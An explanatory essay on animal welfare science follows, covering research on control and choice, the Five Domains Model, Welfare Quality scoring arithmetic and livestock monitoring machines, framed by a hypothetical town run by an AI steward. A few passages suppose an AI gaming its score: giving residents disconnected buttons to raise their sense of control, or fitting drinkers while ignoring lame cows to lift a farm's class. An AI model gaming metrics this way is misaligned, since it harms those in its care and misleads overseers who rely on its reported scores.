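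In a study of only two polar bears at one zoo, the bears paced less and played together more when they could enter their private dens, yet they spent only 2 percent more of their time there. Perhaps having the option benefited them in itself. Or perhaps a nervous bear is calmer if it knows it can retreat, so the dens would be useful even when empty.

### Working for free food

Many animals will work for food even when the same food is freely available beside them, which psychologists call *contrafreeloading*. Glen Jensen named the behaviour in 1963, after he offered some 200 rats a bowl of food pellets and a lever that delivered the same pellets. Many of them got part of their meal by pressing the lever. Browning and Veit mention maned wolves that spent a lot of time searching for scattered food when they could have eaten from a tray.

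If animals wanted only food, this would make no sense, so it is tempting to conclude that they enjoy earning it. But there are at least four other explanations:

- *Habit.* The more often Jensen had rewarded a rat for pressing before the test, the more of its food it earned by pressing.
- *Instinct.* A wolf may search because searching is what wolves do near food, whether or not it enjoys it.
- *Information.* A wild animal benefits from knowing where else it could find food if its usual supply ran out. Ian Inglis and colleagues argued for this explanation in a 1997 review, and it fits the finding that hungry animals contrafreeload less.
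- *Boredom.* In a bare cage, a lever may be the only thing to do.

Browning and Veit think careful experiments have not shown that explanations like these fully account for the behaviour. Boredom would still be a reason to give an animal something to do, but the animal might need entertainment rather than control. Comparing it with a yoked partner that heard the same clicks and saw the same pellets drop, but had no control over them, would help to separate the two. The habit is also not universal. When Mikel Delgado and colleagues offered 17 pet cats a food puzzle and a tray in 2021, the cats mostly ate from the tray.

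### Plants and visitors in nursing homes

The best-known experiments on people took place in homes for the elderly, where residents are safe and fed and staff decide most things. In 1976 Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. The administrator told the 47 on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives. They could arrange their rooms as they liked, choose which night to see a film, and pick a plant to look after. He told the 44 on the other floor that the staff were responsible for making them happy. They got a plant too, but the nurses watered it, and the staff told them which night to see the film.

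Three weeks later, ratings by the residents, the nurses and an interviewer indicated that 93 percent of residents on the first floor had improved overall, compared with 21 percent on the second. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 residents on the first floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second.

Rodin and Langer first reported the mortality result as highly significant, but the journal printed a correction in 1978 because they had made a calculation error and the difference was only marginally significant. Popular accounts still repeat the result as if it were established. By a standard test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. That test overstates the evidence because it assumes that the researchers assigned each resident separately, when they assigned whole floors. Nobody could distinguish the effect of better nurses or a bout of flu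 on one floor from the effect of the plants. The residents also received several things at once, including a speech about their competence and something living to care for.

Richard Schulz's experiment, also from 1976, is less famous but separates control from other benefits much better. He assigned 40 residents of a retirement home at random to four groups, and students visited three of the groups for about two months. In one group, residents decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Residents in the second group were visited on a matching schedule, which they knew in advance but did not choose. The third group's visitors came unannounced, and the fourth group had no visitors.

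Residents who controlled their visits ended up healthier, happier and more active than those with unannounced visitors or none, but residents who only knew when to expect a visitor did just as well. With ten people in each group, Schulz could have missed a modest difference, but the result fits what happened when yoked rats got a signal that the shock was over. This complicates the case of the town, because the system there could be perfectly predictable and might then provide a good part of what people seem to get from control without giving them any.

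When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up two, two and a half and three and a half years after the study ended, the residents who had benefited had declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the other two groups had stayed about the same. The decline included residents who had known the visiting schedule but hadn't chosen it, so it doesn't fully fit the usual description of harm from taking control away. Losing the visitors can't be the whole explanation either, since the residents with unannounced visits lost theirs too. Schulz and Hanusa thought the difference from Langer and Rodin's result might lie in what people had learned. Langer and Rodin's residents had heard that they were capable of running their own lives, which stayed true when the researchers left, whereas Schulz's had come to depend on an arrangement that ended.

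Špinka similarly warns that an animal that develops its abilities in a rich environment may be worse off in a barren one than an animal that never developed them. The mink, too, may want a pool only because they have had one. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb reject this as a reason never to offer control. They argue that animals need to act for themselves to develop properly in body and mind, and that many stay motivated to do so even after a deprived upbringing. A less drastic option for an AI steward is to avoid giving people powers it expects to take back.

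### Too little evidence and too many options

In *The voice of choice*, Rust, Clegg and Fernandez (2024) searched three databases for experiments that gave animals at least two options at once, compared this with having no choice, and measured welfare. They found only 13 papers, most of which reported better behaviour or physiology when animals could choose between enclosures, foods or enrichment devices. A couple had unclear or neutral results. Browning and Veit add that the review could not separate the pleasure of choosing from the benefit of getting a preferred option.

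Most research on choice and control has used primates, according to Englund and Cronin. Primates eat varied diets and live in complicated societies, so choice may matter more to them than to an animal like a carp. This seriously limits how far the findings can be generalised to all animals, but it is less of a problem when applying them to humans, who are primates too.

More choice isn't always better, though the evidence that too many options put people off is inconsistent. In a 2000 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, about 30 percent of shoppers who stopped at a display of 6 jams bought one, compared with 3 percent at a display of 24. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect of having more options was close to zero, with large differences between studies. Englund and Cronin say it is unclear whether animals suffer from having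 too many options.

Some decisions are painful however few options there are. Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar interviewed parents in France and the United States whose newborns had died after doctors withdrew life support. In the United States the parents had usually made the decision, and in France the doctors had. The American parents felt more guilt and doubt, but few of them wished someone else had decided. This suggests that people may want control even when exercising it feels terrible.

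### A test meant to protect dogs

Keepers often take control away from animals to protect them. *Agency denied* (Foltin, 2026) examines PADA, a test of whether a dog is suited to visiting patients or schoolchildren. The test's stated purposes include protecting the dogs' welfare, which is sensible enough, since a dog that panics around wheelchairs shouldn't work in a hospital.

The test has 18 exercises. In one, a stranger handles the dog roughly, as if checking it for a microchip. In another, the dog meets a covered figure in a wheelchair in a dark corridor. The dog also faces sudden screams, a crowd of approaching strangers and someone taking away its meal. It is on a leash for much of the test and has no agreed way to refuse. Foltin compared each exercise with the guidelines of an international association for work with animals, with the Five Domains Model and with Špinka's levels of agency.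 No exercise fully met the guidelines, and Foltin rated most as giving the dog no agency.

Foltin's most interesting objection is that the test could pass dogs that hide their distress and send them to work in places that distress them. A frightened dog may freeze or try to appease people, and an examiner can mistake either for calm. The leash also keeps the dog from walking away, which would be the clearest sign that it wants to leave. Foltin proposes letting the dog off the leash, waiting for it to approach, and recording a refusal as a choice that the examiner respected.

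This argument is about the test's design. Foltin rated only the exercises and did not compare the stress of dogs in the original and revised versions. The scoring counts a lack of choice as a fault in itself, so a test built on commands was bound to be marked down. A defender of the test could also argue that half an hour of unpleasantness is justified if it spares a timid dog years in the wrong job. But that defence only works if the test identifies timid dogs, and a timid dog would show its timidity by leaving if it were allowed to.

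### Real and apparent control

The evidence is strong that control is useful to animals, at least while they know better than their keepers what they want. The evidence that exercising control feels good is moderate, and comes mainly from monkeys that preferred to choose even when choosing gained them nothing. Predictability or better timing could explain much of the other evidence.

No experiment of this kind could show that control is valuable whatever it yields, because an experiment can only measure what control yields. Špinka suggests that agency may be "valuable on its own", as a central part of an animal's nature, and Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb call impeding it a harm "in and of itself". These are judgements about value. Someone who thinks that welfare consists only of feelings can accept every result from the rats, monkeys and nursing homes and still reject them. (Whether liberty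 matters to animals apart from its effects is a dispute among philosophers.)

People can benefit from believing they have control, even if they never use it. Around 1970 David Glass and Jerome Singer played bursts of loud noise to volunteers. Some had a button to stop the noise, though the experimenters asked them not to use it unless they had to. Hardly anyone pressed it, so both groups heard much the same noise. Afterwards the people with the button made far more attempts at insoluble puzzles and missed fewer errors when proofreading. A disconnected button would presumably have had the same effect on anyone who didn't press it.

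If the town's designers decided that control matters because of how it feels, they might add residents' sense of control to the score. The system could then raise the score by giving residents buttons that aren't connected to anything, unless the designers also scored whether the buttons worked.

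## How are many welfare measures combined into one judgement?

If the town's designers add the residents' sense of control to the score, they will have five figures, and eventually two of them will move in opposite directions. A stricter bedtime, for example, might improve residents' health but reduce their sense of control. Someone then has to decide whether life in the town has got better or worse, and a system that pursues a single score needs a rule for deciding this in advance.

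Animal welfare scientists also have to decide how to combine many measures into one verdict. Users of the Five Domains Model leave that verdict to an assessor's judgement, while users of the European Welfare Quality protocol calculate it.

### The Five Domains Model

David Mellor and C. S. W. Reid devised the Model in 1994 to judge how badly research, teaching and testing harm animals. Reviewers had usually looked only at the procedure, such as an injection, and ignored the cage or isolation that went with it. Since 1997, New Zealand's regulations have required the Model in ethics committee reviews of such work.

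An assessor collects evidence in four domains (nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions) and infers from it what the animal feels. The assessor records these inferred feelings in a fifth domain, mental state, which has no measurements of its own. The 1994 version listed only thirst, hunger, anxiety, fear and pain, and used "distress" for everything else. Mellor and colleagues explain that a longer list might have put off scientists who did not yet accept feelings as a subject for research. A 2015 revision added pleasant feelings. The 2020 revision widened the fourth domain, previously called "Behaviour", to cover how an animal deals with its surroundings, other animals and people.

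Nutrition, physical environment and health mainly concern survival. A disturbance inside the body, such as a lack of water, produces a feeling that drives the animal to correct it. Mellor and colleagues call thirst, hunger, pain, breathlessness and nausea *survival-critical* feelings. *Situation-related* feelings, such as fear, frustration, boredom and loneliness, reflect how the animal perceives its circumstances and belong to the fourth domain. They also leave more room for agency, because a bored animal can explore or look for company, while one fighting for breath can hardly choose how to respond.

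Mellor (2017), in *Operational Details of the Five Domains Model and Its Key Applications*, describes survival-critical feelings as ranging from unpleasant to neutral. Relieving the unpleasant ones makes a life less bad without making it good, although a thirsty animal may well enjoy the drink. Situation-related feelings can also be pleasant, for example when an animal plays or looks after its young. A keeper who attended only to the first three domains, roughly what the town's four figures cover, would therefore miss many pleasures as well as boredom. Those three domains still come first in practice, because animals in serious pain or hunger usually ignore chances to do things they would otherwise enjoy.

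### A stabled horse

To infer what an animal feels, the assessor first works out what physical or behavioural impact a sign reflects, then names the feeling that impact probably produces. Mellor and colleagues mention stabled horses whose concentrated feed meets all their nutritional needs but does not let them spend hours a day grazing, as horses are strongly motivated to do. An assessor might record the following about an invented horse of this kind that lives alone in a clean stable.

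| Domain | Evidence | Impact | Probable feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Good weight, drinks normally | Enough energy and water | Little hunger or thirst |
| Physical environment | Lies down readily on dry bedding, neither shivers nor sweats | No strain from cold, heat or hard floors | Comfort |
| Health | Walks soundly, breathes easily | Body works normally | No obvious pain or sickness |
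| Behavioural interactions | Paces at the door, calls to passing horses, ignores the ball hung up for it | Cannot forage for long or join other horses | Frustration, perhaps loneliness |

Mellor and colleagues require evidence that an animal uses an opportunity before an assessor infers any pleasure from it, so an owner gets no credit for a ball the animal doesn't use. They also ask assessors to count each cause of a feeling only once, even if it fits under two welfare domains.

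The assessor can be more confident about some of these feelings than others. Mellor thinks that evidence from neuroscience and behaviour is good enough to identify thirst, pain, fear and frustration, but that boredom, loneliness and helplessness are harder to tell apart. In this case the owner could bring in a second horse and see whether the calling stops.

The assessor then grades the harm from A (none) to E (very severe) and the benefits from 0 to +++. This horse might get a C for frustration and a 0 for the ball. Mellor and colleagues have rejected numerical grades for harm from the start, because numbers would suggest more precision than the judgements have. They also see no way to calculate an overall quality of life, since nobody can determine how much one feeling matters relative to another. The assessor therefore sums up the horse in words, as healthy, comfortable, fairly frustrated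 and possibly lonely. This description can't be used to rank the horse against a lame one in a friendly herd, but the owner can see from it that the horse needs company and more hay.

The 2020 version does use numbers for one purpose, to score friendly contact with people. Assessors score its frequency, variety, duration and form from 0 to 3 each, then add the scores for a total of up to 12. A zero on any of the four makes the total zero. Mellor and colleagues warn that the totals can show whether one animal's situation has improved, but not whether that situation is better than a different one.

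### Pairing care with its purpose

At least 56 organisations have adopted the Model, according to Littlewood and colleagues, and many of them use its headings to list what they provide. In 2016, Mellor designed a separate framework for that purpose, the Five Provisions, which pairs each item of care with the experience it should produce. Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor revised the framework in June 2026.

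| Provision in 2026 | Name in 2016 | Experience it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Good Nutrition | Good Nutrition | Little hunger or thirst, and pleasure in eating |
| Good Living Space | Good Environment | Physical, thermal and sensory comfort |
| Good Health | Good Health | Little pain, nausea or breathlessness, and the pleasure of being fit |
| Appropriate Choices | Appropriate Behaviour | Little fear or anxiety, with interest, engagement and a sense of control |
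| Integrated Care | Positive Mental Experiences | More pleasant experience than unpleasant |

"Appropriate Behaviour" was a poor name for something a keeper provides, because the animal produces its own behaviour, as the pacing horse does. A keeper can't provide agency directly either, but can offer options that lead to different results and suit the animal's abilities. John Webster, whom Littlewood and colleagues credit with originating the Five Freedoms, has independently changed the freedom to show natural behaviour to "freedom of choice".

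"Positive Mental Experiences" had a similar fault, since it listed a result among the things to provide. Under its replacement, "Integrated Care", everyone who handles an animal should deliver the other four consistently throughout its life. This still allows temporary restrictions, such as caging an animal while a broken leg heals.

Scoring both the choices a steward offers and the residents' sense of control would help the town's designers rule out disconnected buttons, because the choices would have to work. A steward scored only on the choices it offered could also provide hundreds that nobody wanted. Using both scores would rule this out, because the residents would have to benefit from the choices.

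An organisation that checks only provisions has not assessed welfare. SPCA New Zealand, for example, certifies farms under standards arranged by the Model's domains. The standards specify what farmers must supply, and the SPCA certifies farms without judging how any particular animal feels. Littlewood and colleagues think such audits are valuable but should not be called welfare assessments, however thorough they are. The stabled horse could pass a checklist of feed, bedding, veterinary care and toys.

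### Two farms and three averages

The Five Provisions contain no rule for weighing good nutrition against poor choices. Buyers, inspectors and governments often want one, because they have to compare farms.

Suppose inspectors score two farms from 0 (worst) to 100 (best) on feeding, housing, health and behaviour. Farm A gets 90, 90, 20 and 90, so its animals live well except that many are ill or injured. Farm B gets 70 on all four.

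| Rule | Farm A | Farm B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.5 | 70 |
| Geometric mean (the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) | 61.8 | 70 |
| Minimum | 20 | 70 |

Farm A ranks higher under the mean and lower under the other two rules, so the ranking depends on which rule is used. Under the mean, each point gained on feeding makes up for a point lost on health. Under the geometric mean, it takes more feeding points to make up for each lost health point as health gets worse, and a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. The geometric mean ranks farms in the same order as the sum of the logarithms of their scores, so it resembles the stricter of the two curves for the steward with 100 units. Under the minimum, a gain on one measure can't make up for a loss on another, but farm A gets the same score as a farm with 20 on every measure, which is surely the worse farm.

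### The Choquet integral

Welfare Quality was a large EU-funded project to assess farms and label their products. The Welfare Quality Consortium (2009) published its protocol for cattle, in which most measures describe the animals rather than the buildings. For dairy herds, a calculation turns 63 measures into scores on 12 criteria, such as absence of prolonged thirst. It then combines these into scores for four principles (good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour), which determine the farm's class.

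Some of the project's scientists wrote about its value judgements with philosophers who had questioned them. In that paper, Veissier, Jensen and colleagues (2011), in *Highlighting ethical decisions underlying the scoring of animal welfare*, report that most people do not think a good score on one aspect of welfare makes up for a bad score on another. The designers therefore used a *Choquet integral*, a kind of average that gives weights to groups of criteria as well as to single ones. It works like this:

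1. Put the scores in rising order and start with the lowest, which the farm achieves on every criterion.
2. Take the rise from that score to the next lowest, and multiply it by the weight of the group of criteria that reach the higher score.
3. Repeat for each further rise, and add everything up.

If the scores from lowest to highest are x₁ to xₙ, the result is x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)m₂ + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)mₙ, where mᵢ is the weight of the group of criteria that score at least xᵢ. All the criteria together have a weight of 1, and adding a criterion to a group never lowers the group's weight. But a group's weight need not equal the sum of its members' weights.

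Farm A scores 90 on feeding, housing and behaviour but only 20 on the fourth measure. Its result is 20 + 70m, where m is the weight given to feeding, housing and behaviour as a group. If m is 0.75, the result is 72.5, the same as the mean of the four scores. If m is 0.4, the result is 48. Farm B scores 70 on every measure, so its result is 70 whatever the weights. Farm A therefore beats Farm B only if m is above about 0.71. A person has to choose m, which in effect sets how much three good scores count when the fourth is bad.

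In the real protocol, the integral combines criteria into principles. For good feeding, the absence of thirst has a weight of 0.27 on its own and the absence of hunger has 0.12. A farm that scores 30 for absence of hunger and 90 for absence of thirst therefore gets 30 + 60 × 0.27, or about 46. With the scores swapped, it gets 30 + 60 × 0.12, or about 37. Both results are below the ordinary mean of 60, and the result is lower when thirst is the worse problem. The weights came from a panel of animal and social scientists who had ranked imaginary farms.

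### Drinkers and lame cows

*Evaluating results of the welfare quality multi-criteria evaluation model* (de Vries, Bokkers and colleagues, 2013) reports the most detailed test of the dairy protocol. Trained observers visited 196 Dutch herds, and the researchers could classify 179 of them: 16 as "unacceptable", 85 as "acceptable", 78 as "enhanced" and none as "excellent".

The final class depends on thresholds instead of another average. An "enhanced" herd must score above 20 on every principle and above 55 on at least two. An "acceptable" herd must score above 10 on every principle and above 20 on at least three. By these rules, farm B is "enhanced" and farm A is "acceptable", though one more point for health would make farm A "enhanced" too.

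De Vries and colleagues then changed one measure at a time to a typical value from the next class up and recalculated each herd's class. Fourteen of the 16 unacceptable herds had too few drinkers. Changing that measure to "enough" moved 13 herds up, including four that skipped a class and became "enhanced". Reducing severe lameness to the typical level moved only one herd up.

This comparison is slightly biased against lameness, because the typical herd in the next class still had 5.3 percent of its cows severely lame, while drinkers went all the way from insufficient to sufficient. But the original classes were also strange, since herds rated "acceptable" had up to 47 percent of their cows severely lame, and herds rated "enhanced" had up to 25 percent. Welfare experts in two earlier studies had ranked lameness as the most important measure for dairy cows.

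The calculation hid the problem in one herd where 48 percent of the cows were moderately lame and another 29 percent severely lame. The herd scored 14 for absence of injuries, 65 for absence of disease and 52 for absence of pain, which combined to give 26 for good health. The Choquet integral did limit how much the higher scores compensated for the lowest, since an ordinary mean would have given 44. However, a better average would not have been enough without stricter thresholds. The rules rate a herd unacceptable only if one principle scores 10 or below, or two score 20 or below, so even a score of 14 for good health would not have made this herd unacceptable by itself.

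Other details of the calculation made health count for less. A high cell count in milk is a sign of udder infection, and the protocol treats any herd where more than 4.5 percent of cows have one as having a severe problem. A farmer who reduced the figure from 27 percent to 5 would therefore gain nothing on this measure. The health principle also combines 20 measures, compared with four for feeding, so each health measure has less influence. In 95 percent of herds, health scores fell between 21 and 58, while feeding scores ranged from 7.5 to 100, so feeding could move a herd into a different class much more easily.

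De Vries and colleagues chose about half of the herds from the worst 5 percent on routine records of deaths, udder health and milk production. These herds had higher mortality and more cows with high cell counts, but their Welfare Quality classes were no different from the others'. Because of this selection, the sample can't be used to estimate how common each class is among Dutch farms.

Drinkers have had a similar influence in other studies. According to *Bienestar animal en la práctica, en producciones lecheras, desde la perspectiva europea*, an article on European dairy farming, Heath and colleagues found in 2014 that the thirst score alone gave the correct overall class for 88 percent of farms. *Obtaining an animal welfare status in Norwegian dairy herds* found only two herds in the lowest class, both with very low thirst scores. *Sensitivity of the integrated Welfare Quality® scores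 to changing values* attributes part of this influence to unintended side effects of the calculation.

The protocol assesses thirst by counting drinkers and checking whether they are clean, because its designers had no good measure of thirst in the cows themselves. So although the system was built mainly on observing animals, one of its most influential measures recorded the care they were given. De Vries and colleagues worry that farmers will improve the few measures that change their class and neglect the rest. An AI system rewarded for a farm's class would do this more thoroughly. It would fit new drinkers at once and have very little reason to treat a lame cow.

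Researchers have since proposed improvements. *Improvement of the Welfare Quality scoring model for dairy cows* replaces the sudden jumps in the score for drinkers with a gradual scale, and bases the disease score on a herd's three worst disorders so that good results on the others can't hide them. In *Using expert elicitation to abridge the Welfare Quality protocol*, De Boyer des Roches, van Eerdenburg and colleagues propose a shorter protocol, partly because fewer people had adopted the original than its designers had hoped.

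### Adding up animals

Some ethical choices remain after technical repairs. Sandøe, Corr and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating animal welfare indicators*, point out that Welfare Quality adds up problems without recording which animals have them. Imagine two herds of 100 cows, each with ten lame cows, ten emaciated ones and ten that are afraid of people. In one herd, the same ten cows have all three problems, and in the other, 30 cows have one problem each. The protocol scores the herds identically, though ten cows in the first are probably having a terrible time. Veissier and colleagues explain that the designers organised the scores by problem to make it easier to advise a farmer on what to fix.

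Even with a record for each animal, someone has to decide how to combine the records. Sandøe and colleagues give the example of tail docking, which means cutting off part of piglets' tails to stop other pigs from biting them. In a simplified herd of 30, if no tails are docked, two pigs are badly bitten and 28 are unharmed. Docking every tail hurts all 30, and one pig is still bitten. The philosopher R. M. Hare would have us imagine living all 30 lives in turn, and we would then probably leave the tails alone. John Rawls proposed a principle for human societies that gives priority to the worst off. If we extend it to pigs, which Rawls did not, it favours docking. Derek Parfit described a position in between, which counts everyone but gives extra weight to the worse off. The town's bedtimes raise the same problem if they inconvenience every resident to save one from a stroke.

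Averages can also mislead when suffering begins only above some level of severity. Sandøe and colleagues compare surveys of Danish broilers, which scored walking from 0 (best) to 5, as the British survey did. Between 1998/99 and 2011, the share of birds scoring 3 or worse fell from 30.1 to 3.9 percent, largely because breeders had changed the birds' genes. The share with a perfect walk also fell, from 25 to 0.6 percent, and most birds ended up at 2, a slight abnormality. If birds at 2 can cope and birds at 3 are in pain, the birds' lives got much better, even though the average score worsened from about 1.7 to 1.9. This improvement is likely but not certain, because few researchers have studied how birds at 1 or 2 feel.

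Welfare Quality gives severe problems more weight, so one severely lame cow counts as much as three and a half mildly lame ones. Sandøe and colleagues approve of the aim, but object that the experts made judgements like this in several successive rounds, and by the last round could hardly have kept track of what the earlier ones implied. Their expertise was also in animals, not ethics. In one study, farmers, other citizens and vegetarians disagreed with the protocol's weights and with one another.

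The designers also considered a simpler rule, requiring a farm to reach a class's standard on all four principles. They rejected it as unrealistic because half of the farms they visited would have fallen into the lowest class and the rest would have been only "acceptable". Sandøe and colleagues suspect that this choice protected intensive farming from an embarrassing result. One could reply that a label has to be within reach to persuade farmers to improve. But "acceptable" then means something like "not among the worst at present", and shoppers who see it on a carton of milk will probably take it to mean more.

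### Can judgement replace arithmetic?

The Five Domains Model avoids most of these problems unless people use it to produce a total. Many do, for instance to rank methods of killing rats or possums by how much suffering they cause, usually by asking a panel to score each method. Jordan Hampton and colleagues criticised this practice in 2023. Littlewood and colleagues summarise the critique as concerning the subjective grading of harms, the difficulty of inferring feelings from signs, and how assessors combine scores.

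Littlewood and colleagues reply that several of these objections apply to particular scoring schemes, not to the Model itself. They accept that it is hard to validate inferences about feelings and to combine different indicators, but say that every assessment covering many aspects of welfare has these difficulties. They think assessors can largely address the concerns by reporting their methods, their evidence and how confident they are. They add that none of the objections apply to the Five Provisions, which involve no scores or conclusions about welfare.

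Careful reporting would let readers see where a judgement came from and challenge it, but it would not show whether a second panel would have ranked the poisons in the same order. To find that out, researchers would have to give the same evidence to separate panels and compare their rankings.

The defence of the Provisions holds for planning but not for checking whether a plan has worked. Their overall aim is a life in which pleasant experiences outweigh unpleasant ones. To know whether the stabled horse has such a life, its owner must weigh its comfort against its frustration, but Mellor and colleagues say nobody knows the relative importance of such feelings. This hardly matters in easy cases. If the horse gets a companion, stops pacing and stays healthy, its life has improved however those feelings are weighed.

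Combining measures is hard when one improves and another gets worse, such as when an animal gains a companion but the companion kicks it. An assessor can describe both changes and leave the owner to decide. The designers of an AI steward could similarly have it bring such decisions to the residents. If they instead give it a single score to maximise, they have already chosen how much each measure counts, even if they simply take the mean.

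## What do machines that already tend animals measure?

Machines already help look after farm animals. They milk cows, run heaters and fans, and warn farmers about animals that may be ill. This is usually called *precision livestock farming*, which *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* (Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa, 2022) defines as managing livestock with the principles and technologies of process engineering. These machines are much simpler than the town's system, but they also help keep large numbers of sentient beings alive and fed, and they respond only to what someone chose to measure.

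Most machines that tend animals share a basic design, which *Animal Welfare Implications of Digital Tools for Monitoring and Management* shows in a diagram. A sensor takes a reading, and a program compares it with a target value. If they differ, the program either changes something itself or alerts a person.

### A chicken house that cools itself

Daniel, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Evaluation of an Advanced Ventilation-Control Algorithm to Optimise Microclimate*, tested a program that makes its own changes. They installed it in a South Korean house built for 30,000 broilers, where it works in four steps:

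1. Four sensors near the floor measure the temperature, and the program averages their readings.
2. The program compares the average with a set temperature for birds of that age.
3. It estimates how much heat has to leave the house, using the gap between the two temperatures, the birds' body heat and the heat that passes through the walls and floor.
4. It calculates how much outside air would carry that heat away, and switches on enough fans to bring it in. On very hot days it also turns on wet pads that cool the incoming air.

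Suppose the house has to lose 200 kilowatts of heat and the outside air is 3°C cooler than the air inside. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms, so the house needs about 55 cubic metres of fresh air a second, which takes between five and six of its fans. If the outside air is only 1.5°C cooler, the house needs nearly eleven fans.

For two weeks in September 2024, Daniel and colleagues ran this program in one house and the farm's existing controls in an identical house next door. The new program kept the birds 1.5 to 2°C cooler in hot weather, and the researchers report 16.5 percent lower mortality. With only one house on each side, some other difference between the flocks could explain the lower mortality, but the result is plausible because overheating kills chickens.

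The program sets the number of fans, but people choose the target temperature, based on what helps chickens of that age grow best. Chivarov, Dimitrov and Chivarov (2023), in *Algorithm for Autonomous Management of a Poultry Farm by a Cyber-Physical System*, explain the reasoning behind a similar design, which they tested only on simulated data. Maximum productivity requires a narrower temperature range than the chickens need for comfort, so that they use their feed to grow instead of to keep warm.

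A chicken in that range should be comfortable, so the temperature that suits the farmer's aim is roughly the one that suits the bird. The match is weaker for light. British broilers walked better when they had more hours of darkness, but they ate little in the dark, so a program that set the lights for fastest growth might shorten the night.

### A cough alarm for pigs

Other systems leave the response to a person. For *Monitoring of Respiratory Disease Patterns in a Multimicrobially Infected Pig Population* (2024), Eddicks, Feicht and colleagues tested a commercial cough monitor on a German farm. A microphone records the barn, and software picks out the pigs' coughs, compares the amount of coughing with the previous day's, and produces a score from 0 to 100. A light on the monitor is green at 60 or above, yellow from 40 to 59 and red below 40. The farmer or a vet then has to find out what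 is wrong.

The monitor's manufacturer decides what counts as a problem. *Minimum carbon dioxide is a key predictor of the respiratory health*, another study that used the monitor, notes that the score comes from a proprietary algorithm and the warning levels from the manufacturer's manual.

Eddicks and colleagues followed two batches of about 520 piglets for 39 days each. The monitor's scores agreed moderately well with a person's own counts of coughing (a correlation of about 0.47, ignoring the sign). Some disagreement was to be expected because the person listened only in the mornings, while the monitor ran day and night. The scores were also worse when the pigs' saliva contained more influenza virus. Three of the eight researchers worked for Boehringer Ingelheim, a drug company that makes pig vaccines.

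A cough alarm is useful for detecting a common illness. But it shows a green light whenever the barn is free of coughing, even if a pig lies in a bare pen all day with nothing to do.

### What researchers try to measure

*Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming to support European animal welfare* (Pastorelli, Iacono and colleagues, 2026) reviews 144 studies from 2015 to 2025. It sorts the 100 studies from its search on livestock technology by thirteen indicators that the European Commission has proposed for assessing welfare.

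| Indicator | Studies |
|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 27 |
| Thermal stress | 20 |
| Absence of disease | 13 |
| Locomotion | 12 |
| Body condition (how fat or thin an animal is) | 8 |
| Mortality | 5 |
| Absence of injuries | 5 |
| Comfort when resting | 3 |
| Metabolic health | 3 |
| Individual or group housing | 3 |
| Indoor density | 1 |
| Relationship between animals and people | 0 |
| Use of antimicrobial drugs | 0 |

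The figure for social behaviour overstates how much of the research concerns animals' social lives, because the category also includes feeding, drinking, movement and rest. For example, Pastorelli and colleagues include studies of virtual fences and a method for detecting when goats are about to give birth.

These systems also record what an animal does but not why it does it or how it feels. A sensor can detect that a cow often lies down, but it can't distinguish ordinary rest from the lethargy of illness. *Smart Animal Welfare* (Mason, Wang and Salak-Johnson, 2026) gives the example of an animal that starts to eat less. It may be in pain, have a respiratory disease, be losing out to other animals at the trough, or be stressed by its surroundings. A farmer who knows only that it is eating less may treat the wrong problem.

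Pastorelli and colleagues give a different reason for each zero. Farms already log drug use in treatment records, so nobody needs a sensor for it. Animals' relationships with their keepers are hard to measure automatically because they depend on behaviour, feeling and context together.

The counts are a rough guide because Pastorelli and colleagues searched a single database, did not formally assess the quality of the studies, and excluded some work on behaviour because it included no bodily measurements. None of the thirteen indicators covers mood or choice, so the table can't show how many researchers tried to measure either.

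Researchers may also study a problem a lot because it matters. Willems, Canon and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Welfare Monitoring in Laying Hens*, found that research on hens concentrates on feather pecking and mostly neglects disturbed sleep and piling, in which hens crowd on top of one another. But the people they asked from across the egg industry also considered pecking a leading concern.

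### Twelve threats

Tuyttens and colleagues list twelve ways precision livestock farming might harm animals. They start with direct effects on the animals, then cover effects on farmers, on farming as a whole and on how society regards animals. The harms later in the list generally have less evidence behind them.

There is good evidence that many of the systems are poorly tested. Tuyttens and colleagues cite reviews that found that only 14 percent of the products on sale for assessing dairy cows' welfare had been independently validated, and that only 23 percent of publications on pigs included proper validation. A program that works well on the farm where its designers trained it may fail on another.

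Farmers who use these machines may manage what the machines can measure instead of what matters to the animals. Tuyttens and colleagues expect the technology to strengthen an existing tendency to put animals' physical health ahead of their feelings. They also warn that a program may treat the average animal as healthy and flag only animals that differ from it. Such a program would not flag a bored cow in a herd where most cows are bored.

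In a survey of Italian farms, 48.6 percent had an automated system for detecting when cows were in heat, but only 0.2 percent had one for detecting problems with walking. Difficulty of measurement can't fully explain the difference, because motion sensors on the cow can help detect both. Knowing when a cow is in heat lets a farmer inseminate her at the right time, which pays directly. Sensors limit what researchers can study, but farmers choose among the resulting products partly by what earns money.

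An alarm also does nothing for an animal if people ignore it. In one study that Tuyttens and colleagues describe, dairy farmers went to look at the cow after only 21 percent of disease alerts. They were more likely to go if they got fewer than 20 alerts a day. Designers can raise that percentage by making the alarm less sensitive, but Foris, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI for One Welfare* that the system may then miss real problems. Farmers might instead trust the machines too much and stop checking the animals themselves, but there is little evidence of this so far.

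Other threats are partly conjecture. Machines tend to take over feeding and milking, which animals find neutral or pleasant, and leave people with vaccinations and other jobs that animals find unpleasant. The animals might then become more afraid of people. Tuyttens and colleagues cite a study that found fewer hours of labour per cow on farms with sensors. They also cite studies in which people thought better of animals after spending time with them. In one, students changed their opinions of how intelligent chickens are after training them for two hours. These studies don't show that cows on automated farms are more afraid of people.

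Tuyttens and colleagues also suggest that farmers will adapt housing to the machines. Cameras pick out animals more easily against a plain background, which gives farmers a reason to keep pens bare. Breeders sometimes adapt animals to their housing in a similar way. The reasoning about cameras is sound, but Tuyttens and colleagues give no example of a farm that has changed its housing to suit the machines. Large farms adopt the technology more often, though this doesn't show that the technology made them large.

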